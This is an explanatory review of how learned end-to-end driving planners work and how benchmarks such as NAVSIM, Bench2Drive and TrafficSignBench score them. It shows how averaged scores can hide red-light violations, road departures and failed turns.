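# Why learned end-to-end driving planners break traffic rules and plan unsafe trajectories

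## How end-to-end driving planners work and how they are tested

An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that turns camera images and measurements of a car's own motion directly into a path for the car to follow. It replaces an older design in which engineers split the driving task among separate programs. Many recent planners start from a model already trained on large collections of images and text, and some of these write an explanation before generating the path. Such planners score well on standard tests, but they also run red lights, ignore signs, leave the road and fail to brake. Researchers have proposed causes at every stage, from the training data to the choice of the final path.

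### One planning step

A planner works in short, repeated steps. One example is Alpamayo 1.5, an open planner that the chip company NVIDIA released in March 2026. According to its technical description, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), each step starts with images from four cameras: a wide and a telephoto view ahead, and one view to each side. Each camera supplies four frames from the last 0.4 seconds. The planner also receives the ego state, the motion of the car it is driving (the ego vehicle). For Alpamayo 1.5 this is the car's last 16 positions, a tenth of a second apart; other planners also receive speed and acceleration. The last input is a route command in words, such as "turn left in 200m" when the car is approaching a junction.

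The planner outputs a trajectory, a list of 64 future positions and headings covering the next 6.4 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 90 metres in that time. Other planners' trajectories cover four or five seconds.

Some information is lost before planning begins, because the software shrinks each Alpamayo image from 1080 by 1920 pixels to 320 by 576. Small objects lose the most detail. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a planner from the driving company Wayve and the University of Tübingen, notes that a traffic light at a large junction may occupy only a few pixels.

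A controller, which is ordinary control software, compares the planned trajectory with the car's actual motion and works out steering and acceleration. SimLingo has two controllers. One sets the speed from planned positions a quarter of a second apart, and the other sets the steering from points one metre apart along the path. After the car moves a little, the planner starts again with new camera frames.

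The car therefore never follows most of each plan. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) ran its planner twice a second in simulation, and each plan covered five seconds, so the car followed roughly the first tenth of a plan before the next one replaced it. A mistake in the fourth second of a plan may do no harm if later plans correct it. A small mistake at the start of every plan is worse, because it changes where the car goes and therefore the images used to make the next plan.

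### Modular and end-to-end systems

The older design is a modular stack. A perception module finds the lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go, and a planning module chooses a path. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2025) traces this layout to the cars of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 robot-car race, which used hand-written state machines or search procedures to produce the path. Engineers could build, test and improve each module separately, but errors in one module carried over to the next. If the perception module missed a cyclist, the later modules had no way to detect the cyclist.

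An end-to-end planner learns the whole mapping from sensor data to driving path at once, so errors in the final path can be used to correct the early layers too. However, the network contains no explicit rule that the car must stop at a red light. If a modular car runs a red light, an engineer can check whether the detector missed the light or the planning module mishandled it. With an end-to-end planner, that question may have no clear answer. The difference is one of degree, since networks such as UniAD and VAD keep recognisable perception and prediction tasks inside a single model.

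End-to-end planners also differ in how many plans they consider. UniAD outputs one trajectory, while other planners rank many candidates. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. A planner can score a fixed list of trajectories, typically 8,192 of them, or it can generate dozens of proposals to suit the scene. A planner that ranks candidates can fail even when a good plan is among them, because it may rank a worse one higher.

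### What a vision-language planner adds

A vision-language planner is an end-to-end planner built on a model already trained on images and text. Researchers often call it a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Its developers hope that general knowledge will help in situations that are rare in driving data. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a siren, which such a model may already associate with giving way.

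| Planner | Pretrained model | Camera input | Text before the trajectory | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Cosmos-Reason2, 8.2 billion parameters | Four cameras, four frames each | One sentence giving a decision and its cause | 6.4 seconds, from a generative head |
| AutoVLA | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | Three cameras, four frames each | Optional; scene, key objects, intentions of others, decision | 5 seconds, as ten action tokens |
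| SimLingo | InternVL2, 1 billion parameters | One camera image | Short comment on the next action and the reason for it | Points by time and by distance, all in one pass |

The text before the trajectory is called the reasoning trace. Not every vision-language planner has one. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left it out of *NORD*, partly because it takes time to generate. Zhou and colleagues measured the delay in AutoVLA, which took about one second per plan without the trace and 10.5 seconds with it, before further training taught the model to skip the trace in simple scenes. A 10.5-second delay is workable in a simulator but not in traffic. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the Alpamayo design, reports a complete step in 99 milliseconds.

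Language models produce text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AutoVLA produces driving plans the same way. Its vocabulary includes 2,048 extra tokens, each representing half a second of physically possible motion, and a plan is a sequence of ten. When Zhou and colleagues had the model write coordinates as ordinary text instead, its plans scored worse and took almost twice as long to generate.

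Alpamayo has a separate generative head, a network of 2.3 billion parameters that refines random noise into a trajectory over several passes. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), a study of the link between reasoning and action, the head draws on both the image features and the model's internal record of the reasoning trace as it does this. A pedestrian in the road can therefore influence the trajectory through the images, the reasoning text, or both.

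NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which has a 32-billion-parameter backbone and takes input from cameras on all sides of the vehicle. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* dates the release of the model's weights to August 4, 2026.

### Two stages of training

Training usually begins with imitation learning. The planner produces a trajectory for a recorded scene, and the training procedure adjusts the network to bring that trajectory closer to what the recorded driver did next. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 on 80,000 hours of driving. The recorded driver can also be a program. SimLingo learned from 3.1 million samples, or about 215 hours, of driving by a rule-following program with direct access to the simulator's true state.

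A planner that produces a reasoning trace learns to write it in the same training stage, often from text written by a larger model. For AutoVLA, Zhou and colleagues gave a larger model the images and the recorded driver's action, and asked it to explain what caused the action. Human checkers accepted 88.8 percent of 3,000 samples. The larger model therefore knew the action when it wrote each explanation, whereas the planner must write its explanation before it chooses an action.

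The second stage is reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. The planner produces several outputs for the same scene, a reward function scores each, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The most common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output with the others in its group. What the planner learns depends on the reward. On one dataset, Zhou and colleagues rewarded AutoVLA with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which combines checks for collisions and for leaving the road with ratings of progress, safety margin and comfort. The planner's average PDMS rose from 80.5 to 89.1 out of 100, which is a real gain, but on the same measure used as the reward. On a second dataset, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded closeness to the recorded path, which made this stage a kind of imitation too.

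Some planners, including SimLingo and the version of AutoVLA that Zhou and colleagues tested in a driving simulator, went through only the first stage. Sources conflict on the first Alpamayo model, R1. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reinforcement-learning stage and reports gains from it. However, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) treats R1 as trained only by imitation, and *VLADriveBench* lists reinforcement learning as what version 1.5 added. NVIDIA may have released weights from before the second stage. This matters because researchers compare R1 with 1.5 to estimate what reinforcement learning changes.

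### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded moment and scores the plan it returns. The plan does not affect the next images. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car, so each plan affects which images it receives next, and errors can build up.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree completely. The oldest open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. Researchers long used it on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 city scenes, where about three quarters of the scenarios involve driving straight on. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) recounts that AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's recent motion but no images, matched the best planners on this measure. In the closed-loop results that Zhou and colleagues list, the same network completes none of its routes successfully.

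NAVSIM, the benchmark that Dauner and colleagues built in response, is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives real camera images once and returns a four-second trajectory. A simulated car then follows that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the software computes the PDMS from the simulation. Dauner and colleagues removed the easiest scenes, which lowered the average score for simply holding speed and direction from 79 percent to 22 percent. The planner receives no new images during the simulation, so it cannot correct its plan and its errors cannot accumulate. Some papers, including *FlowR2A*, still label NAVSIM results as closed-loop metrics because a simulation produces them.

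NAVSIM's recordings come from nuPlan, a large public dataset of real driving; the version in use contains 120 hours. nuPlan also has a closed-loop simulator, in which other cars either replay their recorded paths or react according to a simple car-following rule. The simulator does not generate camera images, so it can test only planners that receive true object positions and a map. Dauner and colleagues used it to show that PDMS agrees with closed-loop results better than distance to the human path does. They tested planners with perfect perception, so their result does not show how well the agreement holds for planners that work from images. Renz and colleagues are more sceptical and write that there is no evidence that open-loop results carry over to closed-loop driving.

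For closed-loop tests with cameras, most academic work uses CARLA, a simulator that draws artificial towns with computer graphics. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 metres long, covering 44 kinds of situation in which the planner must react to other traffic or an obstacle. AutoVLA succeeded on 57.7 percent of the routes. Because CARLA's camera images are synthetic, a planner may behave differently on a real street. NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim reduces the gap between simulated and real scenes by reconstructing its scenes from real recordings. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) reports that over 900 scenes are available.

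*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a dataset from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. It contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving. The test is open-loop, but it compares plans with three alternative trajectories per scene, scored by human raters, instead of a single recorded path. A plan gets a high Rater Feedback Score if it resembles a trajectory they rated highly. Waymo's public ranking uses the scores at three and five seconds, averaged over 11 types of scenario.

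### Rule violations, unsafe trajectories and excessive caution

A rule violation is a plan or movement that breaks a traffic law. An unsafe trajectory would take the car into a collision or off the drivable road, or leave too little time to react. Either can occur without the other. Excessive caution means stopping or slowing without cause, for instance at a green light.

The first two often occur together, but neither implies the other. A car that runs a red light at an empty crossroads breaks the law but endangers no one. If the car's light is green and a van comes from the left through its own red light, a plan to continue at the same speed is legal but ends in a crash. The list of driving decisions that NVIDIA used to label training data for *Alpamayo-R1* allows for both possibilities. It includes briefly crossing a lane line to gain distance from an obstacle, and it notes that a car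 must sometimes yield even when it has the right of way.

Benchmarks sort checks into these categories differently. Li and colleagues, for example, classify leaving the drivable area under rule compliance, although its main danger is physical. Comparing individual checks is therefore more reliable than comparing categories.

Excessive caution is easier to overlook because a stationary car rarely causes a crash in a simulator, and NAVSIM disregards some collisions that happen while the ego vehicle is standing still. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in reasoning data used for training, which repeatedly had the car stop at a stop sign without justification. They had to specify in their own labels that a car that has already stopped may go, and that a sign for another lane does not apply. Test scores can also hide how a planner failed. Li and colleagues observe that a planner can get a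 PDMS of zero either because the car hit another road user or because it never moved.

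## How a high average score can hide failures

### The PDMS formula

NAVSIM scores each scene separately and then averages the results. For one scene, Dauner and colleagues define the Predictive Driver Model Score as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. NC and DAC act as gates: if either is zero, the scene scores zero, however good the plan was in other respects. The detailed rules come from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*:

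- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. A collision counts as the car's fault if it hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or has a side impact while in a junction or across several lanes.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas, even briefly.
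- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could cover safely in the same scene. PDM-Closed knows the true positions of all road users.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would hit something within 0.9 seconds by holding its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.

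A plan that passes every check and covers 80 percent of the reference distance scores 92. If the same plan follows the car ahead so closely that it fails the TTC check, it scores 50. A car that stays still when it has room to move, but passes the other checks, scores 58, so Li and colleagues' example of a car that scores zero because it never moved does not fit the formula.

The PDMS formula has no term for traffic lights or stop signs, so a plan that runs a red light and hits nothing can score 100. The same gap affects planners trained to raise the PDMS. Dauner and colleagues tried a traffic-light check but left it out because nuPlan's labels often wrongly showed the human driver running a red light. They also left out speed limits. The software records driving on the wrong side of the road but gives it no weight.

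### How averaging trades failures against progress

If a planner scores zero in a share f of the scenes and averages m in the others, its overall score is (1 − f) × m. A planner that scores zero in 5 percent of scenes and averages 94 in the others gets 89.3. It ranks above a planner that scores zero in 1 percent of scenes and averages 90 in the others, which gets 89.1. On NAVSIM's standard test set of 12,146 scenes, the higher-ranked planner would score zero in about 607 scenes and the other in about 121.

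Small gains in ordinary driving can offset many failures because progress has a large weight. Raising EP by 0.1 adds about 4.2 points to a scene that passes both gates. A planner that averages 90 with no failures could make that gain in every scene, start scoring zero in 4.4 percent of them, and still average 90.

Real results show the same trade-off. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a PDMS of 94.6 for its planner DrivoR, almost equal to the human drivers' 94.8. The human drivers scored 100 on both gates, partly because Dauner and colleagues had removed scenes in which the human scored below 80. The human drivers lost nearly all their points on progress, averaging 87.5. DrivoR averaged 91.6 on progress but only 99.2 on drivable area compliance. That check is pass-or-fail, so a score of 99.2 means DrivoR's car left the drivable area in roughly 100 scenes.

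Readers can rarely tell from published tables of subscores how many scenes scored zero, because the tables do not show whether a planner failed both gates in the same scenes. Readers also cannot calculate the overall score from these tables. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged subscores into the formula, and the error can be large. For the planner DiffusionDrive, the averaged subscores give 85.4, but the actual PDMS is 88.1. A plan that hits a car usually fails the TTC check as well, so the calculation from averages deducts points twice for one failure.

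### DriveSafer and the scenes that score zero

In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) started from DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses camera images and lidar (laser range measurements) to turn noisy versions of typical trajectories into a plan in two steps. They found that it scored zero in 653 scenes, or 5.4 percent, despite its average of 88.1. In 448 of those scenes, the car left the drivable area.

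Sural and Rajkumar changed how they trained the planner and how they chose the final plan. During training, they added separate penalties for planned positions outside the drivable area, positions too close to other road users, and high jerk. They also added a small network layer that predicts where other road users will go.

During driving, DriveSafer makes copies of the planner's top-ranked trajectory with changes of 5 percent in heading or speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre. It adds the planner's second- and third-ranked trajectories, checks all of these against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest. Over a four-second plan, a change of a metre or so can be enough to keep the car on the road.

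| | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Average PDMS | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Scenes scoring zero | 653 | 340 |
| Zeros in which the car left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
| Other zeros | 205 | 186 |
| Average PDMS over the non-zero scenes | 93.1 | 92.9 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. DiffusionDrive's average over its 11,493 non-zero scenes is 88.1 × 12,146 / 11,493, or 93.1. The same calculation for DriveSafer gives 92.9. The average in non-zero scenes hardly changed, so the gain of 2.2 points came from removing failures. Raising 313 scenes from zero to an average of 85 would produce about the same gain.

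Most of the improvement was in staying on the road. Zero scores for other reasons fell by only 9 percent, and the average collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. This pattern is unsurprising because DriveSafer uses a map and assumes that the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane. NAVSIM normally withholds the map from planners and uses it only for scoring, so the result is better evidence of the value of a map than of what a planner could learn from cameras and lidar alone. Sural and Rajkumar report no separate tests of the training penalties and the map check, so the contribution of each is unknown.

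They also list going the wrong way, such as driving straight on after an instruction to turn right, as a cause of zero scores, along with collisions and leaving the road. Under the formula, however, such a plan loses progress points but scores zero only if it also fails the collision check (NC) or the drivable-area check (DAC).

### What EPDMS adds

NAVSIM version 2 fills some of these gaps. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced it with an extended score, the EPDMS. Leaving aside a filter described below, the formula is

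EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

DDC (driving direction compliance) falls to 0.5 or 0 as the car travels further against oncoming traffic. TLC (traffic light compliance) is 0 if the car enters an area closed by a red light. Both are gates, so running a red light can now reduce a scene's score to zero. LK (lane keeping) is 0 if the car stays too far from the lane's centre line for too long, except at junctions. HC (history comfort) repeats the old comfort check but includes the car's motion just before the plan begins. EC (extended comfort) compares the plans from two successive moments and is 0 if their motion differs too much.

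The second change adds a round of scoring from displaced starting positions. Before testing, the software reconstructs each recorded scene and renders camera images from up to 20 positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions are spaced half a metre apart sideways and five metres apart lengthwise. The planner makes one plan from the original images and one from the images for each displaced position.

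A second-stage score counts more the closer its starting position is to where the planner's first plan ended. The weight is exp(−d²/0.2), where d is the distance in metres. A starting position half a metre away counts 29 percent as much as one at the endpoint, and one a metre away counts less than 1 percent as much. *CodeWAM* (2026), which describes the released scoring code, notes that the weights become equal if every starting position is so far away that its weight is negligible. The software then multiplies the first-stage score by the weighted second-stage average, so 90 in both stages gives 81.

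Scores on the resulting test, navhard, are much lower. On the March 2026 leaderboard, DrivoR had an EPDMS of 54.5, and PDM-Closed led with only 56.6 even though it was given the true positions of other road users. DrivoR's 54.5 is not directly comparable with its PDMS of 94.6, because navhard contains harder scenes and multiplies two scores. DrivoR stayed within the drivable area in 98.2 percent of the original scenes and 91.6 percent of the displaced ones.

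A score of 99 percent on the traffic-light gate is poor evidence that a planner obeys traffic lights. A baseline that holds its speed and heading without using any images scored 99.3 percent in the first stage, and all eleven planners on the leaderboard scored between 99.3 and 100. Perhaps few scenes have a red light that the car could reach within a four-second plan, or perhaps the filter cancels many of the violations.

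Cao and colleagues tested whether their method predicts closed-loop results, using 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator, again with perfect perception. Its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage version. They left out the terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan's closed-loop scoring does not support them. The result therefore supports the two-stage design but does not validate the traffic-light gate.

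Papers use the name EPDMS for different tests. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.4 for its planner on NAVSIM's standard scenes and 48.3 on navhard. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting scores from the standard scenes without the second stage. The scoring code also has two versions, from before and after a correction to the filter, and *DriveFuture* (2026) lists results from each version separately.

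### The filter for human violations

Before combining the EPDMS terms, the software runs the recorded human trajectory through the same checks. If the human driver also fails a check in that scene, the software changes the planner's result on that check to a pass.

Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the filter. Some apparent violations come from faulty labels, the problem that had kept traffic lights out of the PDMS. Others are sensible driving, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. Without the filter, a planner would lose points for such maneuvers.

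But the filter depends only on whether the human failed the same check, not on why or how badly. If the human driver leaves the drivable area by a few centimetres while passing a parked lorry, a plan that takes the car well onto the pavement in that scene would pass the drivable-area check. Likewise, if the human actually ran a red light, the planner may run it without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may overlook important failures, since human driving is not always safe.

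The filter can also excuse errors that no human made. The software simulates a car following the recorded human path, using the same method as for the planner's trajectory, and checks that simulation instead of the recorded path. If the simulation becomes unstable, both cars may appear to leave the road, and the filter turns the planner's failure into a pass. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) found that when both simulated cars failed in NAVSIM 2.2, the software changed nearly all the planner's failures on drivable area, driving direction and lane keeping into passes. The audit covered single-stage scoring of the original scenes, so it does not show how much the problem affects the navhard leaderboard.

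### Driving score and success rate on Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive, the set of short CARLA routes, has two main measures. The driving score gives partial credit. Each route's score is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, and the driving score is the average over all routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes within the time limit and without any infraction.

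A car that runs one red light and reaches its destination scores 70 points for the route. If it also hits another car, it still scores 42. In NAVSIM, an at-fault collision with a vehicle would reduce the score for the scene to zero.

A planner that finishes every route but runs one red light on each would have a driving score of 70 and a success rate of zero. Another planner that drives 70 percent of the routes perfectly and never moves on the rest would also have a driving score of 70, but its success rate would be 70 percent.

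Real planners also have driving scores well above their success rates. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a driving score of 77.90 and a success rate of 55.00 percent for its planner. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the best version of the planner TF++ has a driving score of 86.97 and a success rate of 71.97 percent. Since a successful route earns 100 points, the unsuccessful routes must have earned an average of about 51 points for the first planner and 54 for the second.

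The design of the routes is one reason a high average score can hide failures. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* notes that each route contains exactly one safety-critical situation. A car can handle that situation badly, finish the route and still collect points for the easy stretches.

Driving too slowly has little effect on the usual Bench2Drive score. CARLA's own scoring multiplies the route score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive instead reports speed as a separate efficiency measure. Bench2Drive also has a longer time limit, which gives slow cars a better chance of finishing. The same planner therefore gets a higher driving score under Bench2Drive's rules. An overly cautious planner can even get a high comfort score. *Multimodal Action Diffusion*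 cites TCP-ctrl, which did so while making little progress and completing few routes successfully.

The success rate is stricter, but a minor infraction lowers it as much as a collision with a pedestrian does. Success rates for particular situations, such as routes with traffic signs, give more detail.

### Displacement error and safety

Average displacement error is simpler than any of these scores. It is the average distance between the points of the plan and the human driver's path, and it includes no checks for collisions, road edges or traffic lights.

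A plan can be dangerous even if it stays close to the human driver's trajectory, and safe even if it departs far from it. If the human stopped just before a crossing and the plan stops two metres further on, the average error may be under a metre, but the car ends up among the pedestrians. If the human waited behind a parked van and the plan safely goes around it, the error may be many metres. In Cao and colleagues' comparison of 83 planners, displacement error had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores.

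*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared displacement error with human judgements of safety in 151 scenes from WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of rare situations. The study excluded scenes where the future was obviously uncertain, where the human driver merely held a constant speed, or where camera errors would have misplaced the trajectories on the images.

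Annotators saw the planner's and the human driver's trajectories on the same camera images. They judged whether the planner's trajectory added a threat that the human's did not, and could answer "not sure". Language-model agents then assigned each threat to one of 32 categories drawn from California's driver's handbook. One agent proposed categories, another checked them against a decision graph, and a third reviewed the result. Human reviewers settled cases the agents could not.

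The labels depended on the annotators' training. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and they agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The two outsiders were less consistent. Sun and colleagues had calibrated the researchers' judgement with extra examples but had no time to do the same for the outsiders.

| Planner | Average displacement error over 5 seconds | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with a collision threat | Scenes with a priority threat |
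|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% | 10% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% | 7% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% | 12% |

Poutine, a vision-language planner, stayed closest to the human path but added threats most often, while RAP, a classical end-to-end planner, strayed furthest and added them least often. However, the comparison covers only three planners, and their displacement errors differ by at most 18 centimetres. The third planner, VMA, is the research group's own, and the group tested its own reimplementation of Poutine. The difference between VMA and RAP is about three scenes.

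Added threats also include much more than crashes. The annotators counted unnecessary manoeuvres and possible future risks, and the largest group of threats concerned poor driving quality. The collision column is closer to what most people would call unsafe, and Poutine's rate in that column is almost twice RAP's. But RAP does worst on priority, so even this safety measure hides differences when it is reduced to one number.

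For a single planner, plans with a higher displacement error, meaning those further from the human path, posed added threats more often. This relationship was stronger when Sun and colleagues measured over five seconds instead of three, and weaker when they compared different planners. A low error is thus a reasonable sign that a planner imitates well, but weak evidence that it is safer than another.

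The Rater Feedback Score, Waymo's measure based on human ratings, can also hide failures. Among the plans with the highest scores, 40 percent added a threat. In one scene, the human driver gave way to a cyclist but the planner did not. Its plan received the maximum score of 10 because it resembled a top-rated trajectory that also failed to give way.

Sun and colleagues also compared the scenes in which five NAVSIM planners scored a PDMS of zero. The planners' sets of failed scenes overlapped by only 17 to 44 percent. The researchers see this as a weakness of the PDMS because they think the same scenes should be hard for every planner under a good measure. The low overlap could also mean that the planners have different weaknesses, in which case two planners with the same average score may need different fixes.

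## Which traffic rules are broken, in tests and on public roads

Ordinary driving offers few chances to break most traffic rules, so researchers who want to measure how often planners break a particular rule have to build scenes in which that rule determines what the car should do. Three such tests from 2026 cover traffic signs, turns at junctions, and work zones and pedestrians. Regulators have reports of violations on public roads, which describe what happened but seldom include how often it happens.

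### Traffic signs

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests planners against 34 signs from the Russian traffic code. It includes only signs that impose a definite duty, such as no entry or a speed limit, and leaves out warnings. In the six other countries checked, between 84 percent (in France) and 100 percent (in Turkey) of the signs have an equivalent. Some signs share a test, so there are 29 types of scenario in four groups: priority (giving way at junctions, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings), speed, obstacles (including bus and bicycle lanes), and routing (such as no-entry signs and banned turns).

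The scenes run in MetaDrive, a simulator that represents roads and vehicles as data, on road layouts taken from maps of Moscow. Smirnova and colleagues arranged each scene so that a car that ignored the sign would probably break the rule. In give-way scenes, a line of cars comes along the main road just as the ego vehicle arrives. In no-entry scenes, the forbidden road is the shortest route to the destination, but a longer legal route exists. Each scenario type has 20 test maps with ten variants each, for a total of 5,800 test scenes.

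The main score is the share of scenes in which the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Scoring compliance alone would reward a car that crashed or got stuck before it could break the rule. The 17 planners were eight standard ones, the same eight with hand-written sign rules added, and one the researchers trained to follow signs. The table shows six of them.

| Planner | Reached destination | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | All types |
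|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (hand-written) | 66.4% | 14.6% | 26.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 67.9% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 73.7% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 56.1% | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 trained on signs | 74.8% | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| CaRL with added sign rules | 81.3% | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

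*The last five columns give the share of scenes in which the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination.*

The standard planners succeeded in only 2.9 to 9.0 percent of scenes, but these figures do not measure how well end-to-end planners read signs. All 17 planners worked from object data, such as the positions of other vehicles, not from camera images. The standard planners also received no information about the signs. A planner that does not know a road is closed to it will take the shorter route, so a routing score near zero is unsurprising. Only three of the eight standard planners are learned. The other five are versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written formula for following other cars.

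The result does show that a planner can do fairly well on the usual measures without obeying signs. CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner but had the lowest combined score. Across nine planners, the driving score had a rank correlation of −0.20 with the combined score. The collision rate predicted the combined score much better, with a correlation of −0.93. However, five of the nine planners were versions of IDM, so neither correlation is strong evidence.

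Smirnova and colleagues then trained PlanT-2 to follow signs. They ran the eight planners with added rules on the 23,200 training scenes and kept the best drives that obeyed the sign and reached the destination. They added the signs to PlanT-2's input and trained it on these drives, which raised its combined score from 5.9 to 72.3 percent. To check that PlanT-2 was using the signs, they hid what each sign meant but left the plate in the scene as an unnamed object. On 580 scenes, this lowered the score from 72.8 to 15.4 percent, which showed that the planner had learned to act on signs and had not simply improved through more practice in the simulator.

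In most of its remaining failures, the planner obeyed the sign but missed the destination. This happened in 24.7 percent of scenes, while it broke the sign's rule in 3.4 percent. Compliance was lowest at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, at about 81 percent. These compliance figures are less certain than the combined score. In the sign-removal test, which used a tenth of the same scenes, the planner with visible signs broke the rule in 9.7 percent of them, but never at a pedestrian crossing.

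TrafficSignBench tests one rule at a time and leaves out rules that have no sign. A planner in a real car would also have to find each sign in its camera images, so it would probably score below 72.3 percent.

### Turns at junctions

Planners that do work from images often fail at a more basic task, making an ordinary right-angle turn. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six released planners on such turns. It used three simulators that rebuild scenes from real recordings and render new camera images as the car moves: AlpaSim (57 turns), Odyssey (113) and HUGSIM (99). The human drivers in the recordings made all 269 turns.

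A planner fails a turn if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, does not take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane line or running a red light does not count as a failure, so the pass rates mostly reflect unsafe trajectories and missed turns.

| Planner | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM | Most common failure on HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% | Leaves the road |
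| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% | Leaves the road |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% | Does not take the turn |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% | Does not take the turn |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% | Stalls |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% | Leaves the road |
| Recorded human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% | Hits an added vehicle |

*Share of turns passed.*

The last row shows results from replaying the human driver's path without reacting to traffic, so it is only a rough reference for what a person would achieve. On HUGSIM, all the replay's failures are collisions with vehicles that the simulator adds to the scene.

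This weakness barely shows in NAVSIM. Gao and colleagues selected 2,406 NAVSIM scenes in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees. The four planners they could compare (WA-JEPA, DrivoR, garage and AutoVLA) produced acceptable turning plans in 86 to 95 percent of these scenes, under a stricter rule that also counted red lights. But each plan started from a position the human driver had reached, and in about half of the scenes the car was already turning. The planner only had to continue the movement for four seconds.

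The pass rates depend heavily on the simulator. Planners passed an average of 64 percent of turns in the simulator their developers had trained on or reported results for, and 36 percent in the other two. A pass rate from one simulator is therefore a poor estimate of how well a planner would turn on a real street. Most planners' failures are still specific to turns. DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage completed 87 to 91 percent of the straight stretches on Odyssey that were similar in length to the turns.

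Between 38 and 48 percent of the failed turns, depending on the simulator, ended when the car left the road. Only about a tenth ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle.

Gao and colleagues investigated why turns fail by running each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts, for example half a metre to one side or one metre per second faster. Most planners had mixed results on 23 to 41 percent of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. AutoVLA had mixed results on 69 percent. The car's approach to the junction rarely explained the difference. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had a heading within two degrees of the successful ones, yet two in five of these still failed. The paths separated inside the junction, where the failing car's heading drifted.

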